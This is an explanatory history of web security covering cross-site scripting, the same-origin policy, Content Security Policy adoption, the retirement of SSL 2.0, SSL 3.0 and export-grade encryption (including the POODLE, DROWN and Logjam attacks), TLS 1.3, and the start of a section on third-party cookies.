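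## Cross-site scripting and the same-origin policy

The harm a script can do depends mostly on what the browser lets it read. When someone opens a page, the browser runs the page's scripts without asking, no matter who wrote them. The first browsers with JavaScript gave those scripts access to a good deal of information unrelated to the page.

### What the first scripts could read

Scott Weston wrote the history-reading script that won a prize in Netscape's bounty. Shostack (1995) forwarded it to the Cypherpunks list on 1 December 1995 in *Re: Netscape 2.0b2 allows for invasion of privacy*. Weston's page collected the addresses of pages a visitor had opened in the same window and sent them to his server, which logged them. Web addresses often contained search terms and sometimes passwords, so the log could reveal more than which pages the visitor had opened. Shostack urged Netscape to run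 only scripts in languages designed with security in mind, such as Java.

Netscape closed that leak within days. But in March 1996, the month of Navigator 2.0's production release, *Cipher*, a security newsletter of the engineers' association IEEE, listed three more holes:

- A page could copy a file from the visitor's disk to any machine on the internet. The visitor had to click a button first, but the button could look innocent.
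- A page could list the files and folders on the visitor's disk and on any network drives.
- A page could record the address of every page the visitor opened during the session and send the list away, again after a disguised click.

Navigator 2.01 let users switch JavaScript off. Honest pages had as little need of this access as of a visitor's history.

### The same-origin policy

Restricting access to other pages was harder, because some scripts needed it. Many sites then put a menu in one frame and the main text in another, and a script in the menu might have to control the text. Grossman (2006), in *The origins of Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, recalls that a malicious site could load another site into a neighbouring frame, read its forms and rewrite the page. Netscape responded with the same-origin policy, which lets a script read another page only if both pages have the same origin, meaning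 the same scheme, host and port.

Suppose a customer logs in to a bank whose pages use the scheme https, the host bank.example and port 443. A script on the bank's menu page tries to read the account number on the page in the next frame. The browser compares the two pages' origins, which consist of the scheme, host and port. All three match, so the browser lets the script read the number.

The customer then opens a page on prizes.example, which loads the bank's account page into a frame. The browser sends the bank's cookie with the request, so the bank returns the real account page, and the customer can see it on the screen. But when a script on the prize page asks for the account number, the browser finds that the hosts differ and refuses. (It has still sent the request to the bank, which later allowed attackers to forge requests in other people's names.)

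Browser makers soon allowed exceptions. One let pages load scripts from other sites, and these scripts run with the authority of the page that loads them, like the advertisers' scripts in Navigator 3.0. If the bank's page loads a visitor counter from stats.example, the counter can read the account number, although a page on stats.example could not. *How the Web Tangled Itself* (Stock, Johns and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 2016 the average leading site loaded scripts from almost 12 other domains. Programmers also used the exception to share data between sites, by wrapping the data in a script that another site could load. Unless they added their own checks, a malicious site could load it too.

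Another exception, `document.domain`, helps companies that spread their pages over several hosts. If a page on accounts.bank.example and a page on help.bank.example both declare their domain to be bank.example, the browser lets them read each other. The accounts are then only as safe as the least secure page on any of the bank's hosts. Browser makers now discourage this. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 survey of the web, found that fewer than 0.5% of sites still changed their domain this way. But that was tens of thousands of sites, and browsers had not yet dropped the feature.

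### When a stranger's text becomes the site's code

The same-origin policy relies on everything in a bank's page coming from the bank or from somebody the bank trusts. In cross-site scripting, a site unintentionally includes a stranger's script in its own page.

A web page is one stream of text containing both the words to display and the instructions for displaying them. Angle brackets mark the instructions, so `<b>` tells the browser to start bold type. A shop's search page might repeat whatever the visitor searched for:

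`You searched for: [the visitor's text]`

If a visitor types `<b>shoes</b>` and the shop copies it into the page unchanged, the browser shows the word "shoes" in bold. The shop's programmer wanted the brackets to appear as ordinary characters. The browser cannot know that, because it receives a finished page in which the visitor's instruction looks exactly like the shop's own. Other instructions in angle brackets start a script, and the browser runs a stranger's script for the same reason. (Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion in AI systems.)

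An attacker has to get such text onto somebody else's screen. A message board does this by showing each visitor's words to the others. For a search page, the attacker can put the text in a link, and anyone who follows the link unknowingly submits the text. The script then arrives from the shop and has the shop's origin, so the same-origin policy lets it read whatever the customer types into the page. Encryption doesn't help, because SSL protects a page only on its way to the browser, and this page already contains the script when the shop sends it.

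The remedy is escaping, in which the site replaces each special character with a code that tells the browser to display the character. The code for `<` is `&lt;`. Each repair is small, but programmers have to make it everywhere a site repeats text from outside, and the right code depends on where in the page the text goes.

### February 2000

Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting Security Exposure Executive Summary*, published on 2 February 2000, described a new class of attack that affected every web server and browser on the market. The same day, the CERT Coordination Center, a security warning service at Carnegie Mellon University, issued an advisory jointly with several US government bodies. CERT noted that message boards had long filtered what their users posted. Other sites had overlooked text they returned only to the person who had submitted it, since nobody would knowingly attack themselves.

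The danger was not obvious to everyone. Shockro (2000), in *Fwd*, forwarded the advisory to the security mailing list Bugtraq and asked whether there was really anything "seriously harmful" in it. The next day Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, set out to correct several misconceptions. The advisory described a whole class of attacks, and any site with more than simple unchanging pages was potentially at risk. Security experts and hackers had known about these problems "for a long time". CERT had received no reports of malicious use, but Hollebeek pointed to attacks on the webmail service Hotmail and the auction site eBay that belonged to the same class. The announcement therefore gives only the latest possible date for when the flaw became known. (Even the name may be older, since Grossman remembers people using it for reading across frames.)

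Microsoft called the attack "conceptually easy to address and prevent", which was true of any single page. But the company also warned that no software patch would be enough. Every organisation would have to go through its own pages, and programmers would have to do it by hand because no automated tools were available. CERT's advisory offered users only partial protection. They could switch off scripts and lose features they needed, or be careful about which links they followed. The makers of server software could patch the pages that their own products generated, such as the "404 Not Found" message, but fixing the rest was up to millions of site owners.

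Browser makers could not block every script that appeared in the middle of a page, because legitimate sites routinely put them there. Microsoft later built a filter into Internet Explorer to detect injected scripts. Researchers showed in 2010 that attackers could bypass the filter and even use it to disable other protections. In their 2009 sample, Stock and colleagues found 30 sites that sent browsers an instruction to turn the filter off, all connected with Google.

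### Two decades of archived pages

It is difficult to measure how well site owners did their part, because the programs on their old servers are mostly gone. But in one form of cross-site scripting, the careless copying happens in the page's own JavaScript after it reaches the browser, and the Internet Archive has been saving that code since 1996. Specialists call this form client-side or DOM-based cross-site scripting. (The DOM, or document object model, is the browser's working copy of a page, which scripts can change.)

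Stock and colleagues took the 500 most important sites of each year from 1997 to 2016. An average of 422 sites per year had usable archived copies, and the study covered 659,710 pages. The researchers opened the pages in a modified browser that tracked whether text an outsider could control reached a function that might run it as code. If it did, their software built a test attack and reloaded the page to see whether the attack worked. Some tests failed only because the altered address was missing from the archive, so the researchers also examined one suspicious case by hand on each of 427 sites and confirmed 142 of these cases.

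Some sites were already vulnerable in 1997. The share of vulnerable sites rose from 2003, when sites began moving more of their work into the browser, and stayed around 12% to 14% from 2007 to 2012. By 2016 it had fallen to about 8%. These are minimum figures, since the Archive's crawler could not log in and missed many pages.

Over the same period, browser makers added several defences that a site could turn on:

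| Defence | What it does | What the site owner has to do | In all three major browsers | Share of leading sites in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP-only cookies | Hide a cookie from scripts | Mark the cookie | 2008 | Over 40% |
| X-Frame-Options | Stops other sites from showing a page in a frame | Send one extra line with the page | 2010 | 53% |
| Content Security Policy | Limits which scripts may run | Check and often rewrite scripts across the site | 2012 | Under 10% |

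Site owners adopted the easy defences, HTTP-only cookies and X-Frame-Options, much faster, but neither removes the flaw. An HTTP-only cookie only limits what an injected script can steal, and X-Frame-Options deals with a different attack, in which a hidden frame tricks the visitor into clicking on something. Sites with HTTP-only cookies were more likely than others to have a client-side flaw, although the sample was too small to establish a real difference. Among sites with X-Frame-Options, the study detected no flaws in the first two years it considered. As more sites adopted the header, the share with flaws rose to about that of sites with no defences, so the early result probably reflected how careful the first adopters were.

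Stock and colleagues concluded that the new defences had no immediate impact on overall security and had at best kept pace with the growing complexity of the web. By 2016 the average script file contained more than 900 statements, and the number of outside domains supplying scripts had almost doubled in five years. Their conclusion seems slightly too gloomy, because the share of vulnerable sites fell by at least a third from its peak while the amount of code kept growing, and a site that repaired nine flaws out of ten still counted as vulnerable. Still, about one leading site in twelve had a detectable flaw of this kind 16 years after Microsoft and CERT publicised cross-site scripting, and these sites had money to spend on security.

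Ordinary patches also often failed to reach visitors. Most sites that used jQuery, the most popular JavaScript library, ran a version with a publicly known flaw.

### Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy (CSP) is meant to protect users when a programmer has already left a page open to injected scripts. The site sends the browser a list of places its scripts may come from, such as its own server and a named supplier, and the browser refuses to run scripts from anywhere else. By default, the browser also refuses to run scripts written directly into the page, because injected scripts usually take that form.

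Most existing sites had many of their own scripts written directly into their pages, and CSP would have blocked these too. CSP therefore has a setting, `unsafe-inline`, that allows them, but a site owner who uses it by itself gives up the protection against injected scripts.

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched Google's index of about 100 billion pages and found 26,011 different Content Security Policies on 1.68 million hosts. Attackers could get round 94.72% of the policies. More than 90% contained a setting that removed the protection, usually by allowing scripts written into the page or scripts from anywhere. At least half of the stricter policies failed too, in many cases because they trusted a host that also served something an attacker could misuse. Of the 15 hosts most often trusted for scripts, 14 had this problem. Overall, 99.34%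 of hosts with a policy got no benefit from it against cross-site scripting.

Some of these owners had adopted CSP for other purposes, such as preventing framing, so their policies were not necessarily failed attempts to stop injected scripts. But among the policies that did try to restrict scripts, the failure rate was almost the same, at 94.68%.

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google proposed replacing the lists of trusted hosts with nonces, random values that the server generates afresh for each page and attaches to its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts with the right value, which an attacker cannot guess. They also proposed a setting, `strict-dynamic`, that lets an approved script load others, so the site does not have to list the sources of those scripts.

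By 2025 the situation had improved somewhat. HTTP Archive found a Content Security Policy on 21.9% of sites that year, up from 18.5% in 2024. But the most common uses were to make browsers load content over encrypted connections and to prevent framing. Of the policies that set rules for scripts, 92% included `unsafe-inline`. That figure overstates the weakness, because modern browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` if the policy also has a nonce, as about a fifth of them did.

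Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, based on a crawl on 13 June 2026, found a similar level of adoption. It counted policies on 170,057 of 819,002 responding sites (about 21%), compared with around 1,400 sites in 2016. Of those policies, 46.8% contained `unsafe-inline`. This is well below HTTP Archive's figure, probably because Report URI counted all policies, including those with no rules for scripts. The company sells tools for managing CSP and so has a commercial reason to stress weak policies, but its explanation for why sites keep the setting is sensible. To remove `unsafe-inline` safely, an owner has to know every script on every page, including those from suppliers, and a wrong guess breaks the site. Over the same decade, protections that hosting companies and browser makers could switch on by default spread much further.

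Cross-site scripting also remains common in new software. MITRE, an American non-profit, ranks software weaknesses each year using public vulnerability records. Cross-site scripting came first in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it had the year before. MITRE had announced no newer list in its *News & Events* (2026) by 28 October 2026. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the number of records for the flaw rose by more than 3,000 in a year.

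The ranking does not prove that the web is getting less safe, because the total number of records also rose and the organisations that publish them labelled the type of weakness more often than before. According to the list, 7 of the recorded cross-site scripting flaws appear in a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, compared with 20 for a weakness that lets outsiders run commands on a server. But programmers are still making a mistake that Microsoft described in 2000 as easy to prevent.

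### Where the rate has fallen

The best evidence that a company can remove cross-site scripting from old software comes from Google. Weichselbaum, in *modern security features for web apps*, counted 1,376 public-facing applications and over two billion lines of code at the company, much of it old. For years Google mostly looked for flaws and fixed them one by one. Spagnuolo, Weichselbaum and Ross (2016) reported that it had paid outside researchers more than $1.2 million in two years for finding cross-site scripting flaws in its products.

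Google's engineers gradually changed the tools so that programmers had fewer chances to make the mistake. With automatic escaping, a programmer writes a page with gaps in it, and the software escapes whatever goes into each gap, so nobody has to remember to do it. Spagnuolo and colleagues said this helped, but that bugs still occurred in complex applications. Kern, who led the prevention work at Google, reported a "drastic reduction" in bugs after several of the company's main services adopted new design patterns. These patterns confined the risky code to a small part of each program, where specialists could check it by hand.

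Automatic escaping on the server does not cover text that a script inserts later, in the browser. Google developed Trusted Types to address this and introduced it in version 83 of its Chrome browser (Google, 2020). When a site turns it on, the browser's dangerous functions reject ordinary text and accept only special objects. The site's programmers can create these objects in one central place that checks or cleans the text first, so reviewers can concentrate on that place. Security Boulevard's *Google fights DOM XSS with Trusted Types* (2021) reported that by July 2021 Google had turned it on for 130 services and had found no DOM-based cross-site scripting in them.

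Report URI's *Google chose CSP* reports that cross-site scripting accounted for 30% of Google's bug bounty payments in 2018 and 4.1% in 2023. Weichselbaum's slides put the 2018 share at 35.6%, but the fall is large on either figure. A share of payments can also fall because a company pays more for other flaws. The stronger evidence is that all the remaining reports in 2023 concerned services Google had not yet converted, and that it had learned of no cross-site scripting in the converted ones for three years.

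These are Google's own results, and the company was unusually well placed to get them. It makes the most popular browser, employs the people who write its applications and could require them to use the new tools. Google's conversion resembled Netscape's repair of its guessable keys in that respect, but took years and covered far more code.

Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, compares a product that is unsafe by design to an extension cord with a plug at both ends. A warning label does little good once the cord is in use, and the manufacturer should have put a socket at one end from the start. Kern argues that programming tools should also be safe by design, because somebody on a large project will always forget the guidance. This supports the older objection to adding security later, but Google's record also shows that a wealthy company can replace unsafe tools already in use.

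Few other site owners have done so. In the June 2026 crawl, only 318 sites required Trusted Types. Yet Report URI says that roughly one in ten page loads in Chrome use some form of Trusted Types, presumably because people spend so much time on a few very large sites. Counting sites therefore understates how well visitors to those sites are protected, but it is a fairly good guide to the position of someone buying from a small shop that has nobody to rewrite its pages.

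## Retiring SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0 and export-grade encryption

SSL 2.0 should have been one of the easier parts of the early web to remove. An administrator can usually switch off an old version of SSL by changing a line in the server's settings, whereas a site owner may have to check every page to remove cross-site scripting. Netscape had a replacement for SSL 2.0 in 1996, but 20 years later about one secure web server in six still accepted the old version.

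### How two computers agree on encryption

SSL begins with a short exchange of messages called the handshake. When a customer's browser connects to a bank, it goes roughly like this:

1. The browser sends a greeting that gives the newest version of SSL it supports and a list of cipher suites, which are combinations of encryption methods.
2. The bank's server picks a version and a cipher suite that both sides support. It also sends its certificate, which contains the bank's public key.
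3. The browser checks the certificate, makes up a secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it. Only the matching private key, which the bank keeps, can decrypt it. (This is RSA key exchange. In the main alternative, Diffie-Hellman, each side contributes part of the secret.)
4. Both sides calculate the same keys from the secret. From then on they encrypt everything and attach a code to each message that reveals tampering.

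Netscape could fix the guessable keys of 1995 on its own, because the fault was in how its browser generated the secret. A fault in the handshake protocol is harder to fix, because the browser and the server have to follow the same rules.

Netscape never released SSL 1.0. Its SSL 2.0 specification is dated 9 February 1995, and SSL 3.0 followed in 1996. The IETF then took over the protocol, renamed it and published TLS 1.0, which closely resembles SSL 3.0, in January 1999. TLS 1.1 came out in 2006, TLS 1.2 in 2008 and TLS 1.3 in 2018.

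### What was wrong with SSL 2.0

SSL 2.0 did not protect the greeting. An attacker who could alter messages on the network could delete the strong cipher suites from the browser's list, and the server would then choose from the weak ones that remained. Neither side could detect the change. Wagner and Schneier (1997), in *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol*, a paper that first appeared in 1996, wrote that this limited SSL 2.0 to "least common denominator" security against such an attacker. (Wagner was one of the two students who had broken Netscape's keys.)

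They also noted that the message authentication code, which detects tampering, did not cover the padding length, so an attacker might be able to delete the end of a message. Turner and Polk (2011), in *Prohibiting Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) Version 2.0*, add that an attacker could cut a session short and the other side could not tell whether it had ended normally.

Specialists noticed these problems quickly. The 1995 specification of PCT, Microsoft's rival protocol, described some of them and included countermeasures. Freier, Karlton and Kocher (1995) circulated a first draft of Netscape's *SSL 3.0* in December, just ten months after the SSL 2.0 specification, and issued a fuller version in November 1996. In SSL 3.0, each side finishes the handshake by sending a code calculated from the secret and nearly all the earlier messages. If someone has altered the list of cipher suites, the codes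 do not match and the connection ends.

A review before release could probably have found the major flaws in SSL 2.0, as with the guessable keys. Researchers later gave a description of the protocol to a program that searches for possible attacks, and the program found the major problems that had led to SSL 3.0.

Wagner and Schneier also found faults in SSL 3.0, one of which was easy to repair. Netscape's sample code did not check that a certain handshake message had arrived, so an attacker could sometimes disable the protection against tampering. A programmer added the check after learning of the attack, and the final version was safe from it. A patch was enough because no legitimate browser or server relied on leaving that message out.

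### Why SSL 2.0 stayed switched on

The SSL 3.0 specification included an appendix on compatibility with SSL 2.0. This was sensible in 1996, because a browser that refused SSL 2.0 could not have connected securely to most existing online shops. But compatibility also let attackers alter a browser's SSL 3.0 greeting to look like an SSL 2.0 greeting.

Paul Kocher, one of the designers of SSL 3.0, found a way to detect this. A browser that supported SSL 3.0 but was using SSL 2.0 put a recognisable pattern in some normally random filler. If a server that also supported SSL 3.0 found the pattern, it refused the connection. Wagner and Schneier admired the method but worried about how it might interact with another feature. They expected this to stop mattering "in the long term when servers stop accepting SSL 2.0 connections".

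The IETF's TLS 1.0 standard of 1999 also warned that the old SSL 2.0 greeting would be "phased out with all due haste". According to a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, the TLS 1.1 standard of 2006 and the TLS 1.2 standard of 2008 repeated the warning.

Mozilla's *Necko:SSL v2 Sites* shows that some of its developers had wanted to remove SSL 2.0 since at least 2001. They wanted this partly for security and partly because a browser could reach SSL 2.0 servers only by beginning with the old greeting, which had no room for extensions, the optional additions that later versions of the protocol used for new features.

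The obstacle to retiring SSL 2.0 was a few thousand sites that supported nothing newer. Financial Cryptography's *SSL v2 Must Die* (2005) gives two estimates of their number in September 2005, one of at most 4,445 servers (about 2%) and the other of about 2,000. Mozilla set out to contact them. A contributor, djcater+bugzilla, took a list from the survey company Netcraft, removed the false entries and sorted the rest by priority, so that volunteers could persuade the hosting companies and webmasters to upgrade. One site on Mozilla's list, the webmail service of a Canadian internet provider, seems not to have upgraded until June 2008.

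In October 2005, security advisories warned of a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let attackers force SSL 3.0 connections back to SSL 2.0. Financial Cryptography's *SSL v2 SNAFU* (2005) complained that none of the advisories its writer had seen recommended the obvious workaround of turning off SSL 2.0. Internet Explorer 7 and Opera 9 turned it off by default in 2006, 11 years after SSL 2.0 was specified, but this dealt only with the browsers.

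### Version fallback and POODLE

SSL 3.0 also remained in use after it was replaced, partly because of a bug in some servers. When a browser offers TLS 1.2 to a server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.0, the server should reply with TLS 1.0. Some servers instead closed the connection whenever they received a version number they did not recognize. Ristic (2016) discusses this fault, known as version intolerance, in *TLS version intolerance in SSL Pulse*.

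Users would have blamed the browser for the failure, so browser makers added fallback. If a connection failed, the browser tried again with an older protocol version, going back as far as SSL 3.0 if necessary.

An attacker who controls a café's wireless network, for example, can block each connection attempt until the browser offers SSL 3.0, even though the browser and the server both support TLS 1.2. The flaws in SSL 3.0 could therefore harm people even when their software and the sites they visited were up to date.

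Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) of Google described such an attack in *This POODLE Bites*. SSL 3.0 adds filler to the last block of a message before encrypting it, but its check for tampering does not cover the filler. By altering encrypted messages and watching which ones the server accepted, an attacker could recover a login cookie one character at a time. Each character took about 256 requests on average, so a 20-character cookie would take about 5,000. A script on another page in the victim's browser could send the requests.

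Google's public announcement in October 2014, *This POODLE bites*, noted that SSL 3.0 was almost 18 years old and that nearly all browsers still supported it. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering (2014) that everyone should have "ditched" it long before.

Nobody could patch SSL 3.0. *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015) explains that the IETF had corrected this kind of fault in TLS with an extension, but SSL 3.0 does not support extensions. The other widely used encryption method in SSL 3.0 was also too weak. The only full remedy was to stop using the protocol, and either the browser or the server could ensure this by refusing it.

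Möller and colleagues accepted that some people could not turn off SSL 3.0 at once. For these cases, they recommended that browsers attach a signal when retrying a connection with an older version. An updated server that supported a newer version would then refuse the connection. The signal protected users only if both the browser and the server supported it.

Firefox and Chrome disabled SSL 3.0 over the next few months, and the IETF prohibited it in June 2015. Once somebody had demonstrated a practical attack, a few browser makers could protect most users without waiting for server owners.

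### DROWN

Browser makers could not do the same against *DROWN*, which Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues published (2016), because the victim's browser never uses SSL 2.0 in this attack. The attack only requires that a server somewhere still accepts the protocol.

Many administrators had left SSL 2.0 on because they thought it harmless. Ristic (2016) recalls that for years people argued there was no need to disable it, since no browsers used it. For email, according to Aviram and colleagues, the common wisdom was that SSL 2.0 was better than no encryption, which is true of a single message. On the main port for delivering mail, 28% of servers still accepted SSL 2.0.

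The danger came from shared keys. For example, a bank's web server might accept only TLS but use the same private key as an old mail server that also accepts SSL 2.0. An attacker can record customers' connections to the web server and send altered copies of the encrypted secrets in them to the mail server. Each reply reveals a little about what the altered copy contained. After enough replies, the attacker can work out the secret for one of the recorded connections and decrypt that connection.

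Aviram and colleagues carried out the attack. For typical settings, an attacker had to record about 1,000 connections to the modern server and make about 40,000 to the old one. The computing took less than eight hours and cost $440 on rented machines. A bug present in OpenSSL from 1998 to early 2015 allowed a version of the attack that took about a minute on a single processor.

They also scanned the internet in January and February 2016 to see how many servers were exposed:

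| Servers with encrypted web pages | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepted SSL 2.0 themselves | 17% |
| Open to DROWN, including through a key shared with another server | 33% (about 11.5 million) |
| Open to DROWN, among those with certificates that browsers trust | 22% |
| Open to the faster version | 26% |

Shared keys thus almost doubled the number of servers at risk, and many of their owners had turned SSL 2.0 off on the web server itself, as the IETF asked. Others had only appeared to turn it off, because another OpenSSL bug let an unusual program connect with encryption methods that the administrator had disabled.

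DROWN adapted an attack from 1998 and applied it to SSL 2.0, whose faults specialists had known about since 1995. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) argues that a thorough audit, including scans for old protocols, could have flagged both the SSL 2.0 support and the shared keys. But before DROWN, an administrator who found these problems might well have thought that fixing them could wait.

After the disclosure of DROWN, OpenSSL's developers changed the library so that nobody could configure a server in the vulnerable way, but server owners still had to install the new version. By 2019 the share of popular sites vulnerable to DROWN had fallen to about 1.2%.

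### How long each prohibition took

The IETF publishes its standards as numbered documents called RFCs, and it announces a retirement by publishing one that forbids programmers to use the old version. The table compares the dates for the four versions the IETF has prohibited.

| Version | A serious flaw was public by | Successor published | IETF prohibition | From flaw to prohibition | From successor to prohibition |
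|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | 1996 | March 2011 (RFC 6176) | About 15 years | About 14 years |
| SSL 3.0 | 2014 | 1999 | June 2015 (RFC 7568) | 8 months | About 16 years |
| TLS 1.0 | 2004 | 2006 | March 2021 (RFC 8996) | About 17 years | About 15 years |
| TLS 1.1 | 2016 | 2008 | March 2021 (RFC 8996) | About 5 years | About 13 years |

The dates in the second column involve some judgement. For SSL 3.0 the table uses POODLE, but Wagner and Schneier had described lesser faults in 1996, and counting from then gives more than 18 years. For TLS 1.0 it uses the weakness behind the BEAST attack, which SSL Labs' *SSL Pulse* dates to 2004. Browser makers worked around it, so it was less urgent than the figure of 17 years suggests. For TLS 1.1 the table uses the date of a paper on attacks that exploit the protocol's reliance on SHA-1, an ageing algorithm that cryptographers already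 distrusted.

The last column varies much less than the one before it. Each version lasted 13 to 16 years after its successor came out, whether its flaws were grave or fairly mild. A working attack sped up the formal end of SSL 3.0, but its replacement was already 15 years old by then. Aviram and colleagues think software makers are wrong to stay compatible with old encryption until an attack is practical, because in cryptography a small theoretical weakness often gives years of warning.

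The date a version was banned is also not the date people stopped using it. Five years after the IETF banned SSL 2.0, 17% of web servers still supported it. By contrast, Böck (2021) wrote in *IETF formally deprecates TLS 1.0 and 1.1* that the ban on those two versions merely codified what was already widespread practice.

*Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) had to update more than 80 other IETF standards, including those for email and internet telephony. Moriarty and Farrell acknowledged that some systems still in operation could not use TLS 1.2 and would lose their connections, and they left operators to weigh that loss against the risk of keeping the old versions.

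The number of servers found to accept the old versions depends on the survey. In *Top 1 Million Analysis*, Helme (2026) analysed a crawl run on 13 June 2026 with support from Report URI. Among about 647,000 popular sites whose TLS version the crawler recorded, 106 used TLS 1.0 and none used TLS 1.1. These counts are a minimum for servers that accept the old versions, because the crawler records only the version that it and the server agree to use. A server that prefers TLS 1.3 but would also accept TLS 1.0 from an old browser counts as a TLS 1.3 server.

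SSL 2.0 is easier to find outside the popular sites. In June 2024, SANS Internet Storm Center's *Support of SSL 2.0 on web servers in 2024* (2024) put the number of web servers that supported it at 450,000 to 500,000, compared with about six million in the DROWN scan. Only 0.1% of the popular sites that SSL Labs tested supported it. Modern browsers hardly ever support SSL 2.0, so in that article Kopriva was less worried about the protocol itself than about the servers that still offer it, which have probably gone without updates for years and have other security flaws. In *SSL 2.0 turns 30 this Sunday*, Kopriva (2025) suggested that it might be time to let the protocol die.

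### Weak keys required by law

Some of SSL's old weaknesses came from US export law rather than haste. In the 1990s the law treated strong encryption much like a weapon and restricted its export, so Netscape had to include deliberately weak cipher suites in SSL. These suites, now known as export-grade encryption, encrypted data with 40-bit keys, and in later versions of SSL they also limited the keys used for key exchange to 512 bits. A slower and more careful company would have had to do the same if it wanted customers abroad.

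Wagner and Schneier called the weakened modes "the common case" in 1997, and wrote that nothing in SSL's design could improve their secrecy. A shop that wanted foreign customers had to accept these modes. The US government relaxed the rules in 2000, and new browsers everywhere could then use strong keys. But servers and browsers kept the weak cipher suites, because removing them would have cut off people with old software and keeping them seemed harmless.

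By 2015, in Aviram and colleagues' words, the weak methods were "broken even to enthusiastic amateurs". Two attacks published that year exploited them. FREAK, as *Cryptography Vulnerabilities on HackerOne* (2021) describes it, let an attacker downgrade a connection to a 512-bit RSA key. Logjam did the same to Diffie-Hellman. In both cases the attacker could then break the short key and read or alter the traffic, even though the browser and server would otherwise have used strong encryption. DROWN, published a year later, exploited the 40-bit keys.

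Logjam also relied on a gap that specialists had known about, in a slightly different form, for almost two decades. When a server sends its half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange, it signs the numbers so that nobody can replace them. Wagner and Schneier had pointed out that the signature in SSL 3.0 did not cover which type of key exchange the numbers were for, so an attacker could present them as belonging to a different type. They thought the faults they found were easy to fix without redesigning the protocol, but the signature in TLS 1.2 still did not cover the chosen cipher suite.

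Export-grade encryption complicates the case against Netscape's speed, because it lasted for the same reasons as SSL 2.0 even though nobody had introduced it in a hurry. Once millions of programs support a weak option, removing it takes a long time, whatever the reason it was added. Netscape's haste did add weaknesses, such as the unprotected greeting, to the ones that the law required.

### TLS 1.3

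The IETF designed TLS 1.3 differently, letting cryptographers attack the protocol before it was final. The work took years. *What's in a Downgrade?* (2018), a study of attacks that force connections onto weaker settings, dates draft 10 to 2015 and draft 25 to 2018. Aviram and colleagues describe the work of one group, which found that an attacker might use an older version of TLS to impersonate a server running TLS 1.3 if both versions used the same certificate. This was the same general danger as in DROWN, and the group reported it while TLS 1.3 was still a draft.

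TLS 1.3 also removed old options. It dropped RSA key exchange, which DROWN depended on, and the block encryption method that POODLE exploited. It limited Diffie-Hellman to a short list of strong settings, so a server could no longer choose a 512-bit one. The server now signs the whole handshake up to that point, which fixes the flaw that Logjam exploited. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to an older version, it puts a marker in one of its random numbers so that a browser that also supports TLS 1.3 can tell that someone has interfered.

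Ristic warned in August 2016 that many servers would fail when a browser offered them a version number they did not know. By January 2017, TLS 1.3's designers had changed how browsers announce the version. A browser using TLS 1.3 now puts TLS 1.2 in the original version field and lists TLS 1.3 in an extension, which old servers ignore.

Firewalls and other network equipment caused a further delay. Some of these devices inspected the handshake and blocked connections when its format was unfamiliar. None of them belonged to the browser makers or the site owners, and most users did not know they existed. Browser makers spent much of 2017 testing variations, and the designers made the TLS 1.3 handshake resemble one in which two computers resume an earlier TLS 1.2 session. The IETF published the standard in August 2018.

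TLS 1.3 is good evidence for analysing a protocol before release, but it is not a fair comparison with SSL 2.0. The designers of TLS 1.3 could learn from more than 20 years of published attacks, many of them on versions already in use. Netscape had little of that experience in 1995.

In Helme's crawl, 89% of the sites with a recorded TLS version used the new TLS 1.3, up from 68% in 2022. Helme gives much of the credit to hosting companies and other large providers, which change the default settings for thousands of sites at a time. Large providers also spread post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Some 44% of all responding sites used it to agree on keys, mostly because Cloudflare and Google had switched it on for their customers.

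Such changes may soon have to go faster, because Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They added that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

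Web connections can use post-quantum key agreement only with TLS 1.3, so TLS 1.2 is now the version to retire. How's My SSL?, a service that tests the encryption of browsers and other programs, announced in *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) that it will start to rate TLS 1.2 connections as "Bad" on 14 December 2026. In Helme's crawl six months earlier, connections to 70,395 popular sites still used TLS 1.2.

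## Third-party cookies and thirty years of attempts to restrict them

Engineers recognised the main privacy problem with cookies in February 1996, about 17 months after Netscape first put them in its browser. They also had a remedy, a change to one default setting, which browser makers could have made without waiting for server owners. Thirty years later, Chrome, the most popular browser, still lets advertisers use cookies to follow people from site to site by default.

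### How a cookie is set and returned

When a customer puts a book in an online shop's basket, the shop's server adds a line such as `Set-Cookie: basket=731` to its reply. The browser stores the number and adds `Cookie: basket=731` to its later requests to that shop. The server can then look up basket 731 and find the book. A site can recognise a logged-in customer in the same way.

Before cookies, programmers put such numbers in page addresses or in hidden parts of a form. A customer who pressed the Back button could lose the latest items from the basket, and anyone could edit the number. After one of Netscape's customers asked for a better method, Lou Montulli, a Netscape engineer, designed the cookie. The browser supported it by September 1994, a few weeks before the company announced its public beta.

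A page can contain pictures from other servers. The browser fetches them automatically, and each of those servers can set a cookie too. If the server belongs to a site other than the one the user is visiting, its cookie is a third-party cookie. Suppose a medical site, health.example, and a garden shop, garden.example, have no connection except that both show advertisements from ads.example:

1. On Monday, a visitor reads an article about back pain on health.example. The browser requests the advertisement from ads.example, and the request includes the address of the article.
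2. The advertiser's server finds no cookie in the request, so it sends `Set-Cookie: id=4817` along with the picture. It also records that visitor 4817 read about back pain.
3. On Thursday, the same person looks at lawnmowers on garden.example. The browser requests another advertisement from ads.example and sends `Cookie: id=4817` with the request.
4. The server finds record 4817 and adds the lawnmowers to it. The advertiser can now choose an advertisement for a lightweight mower.

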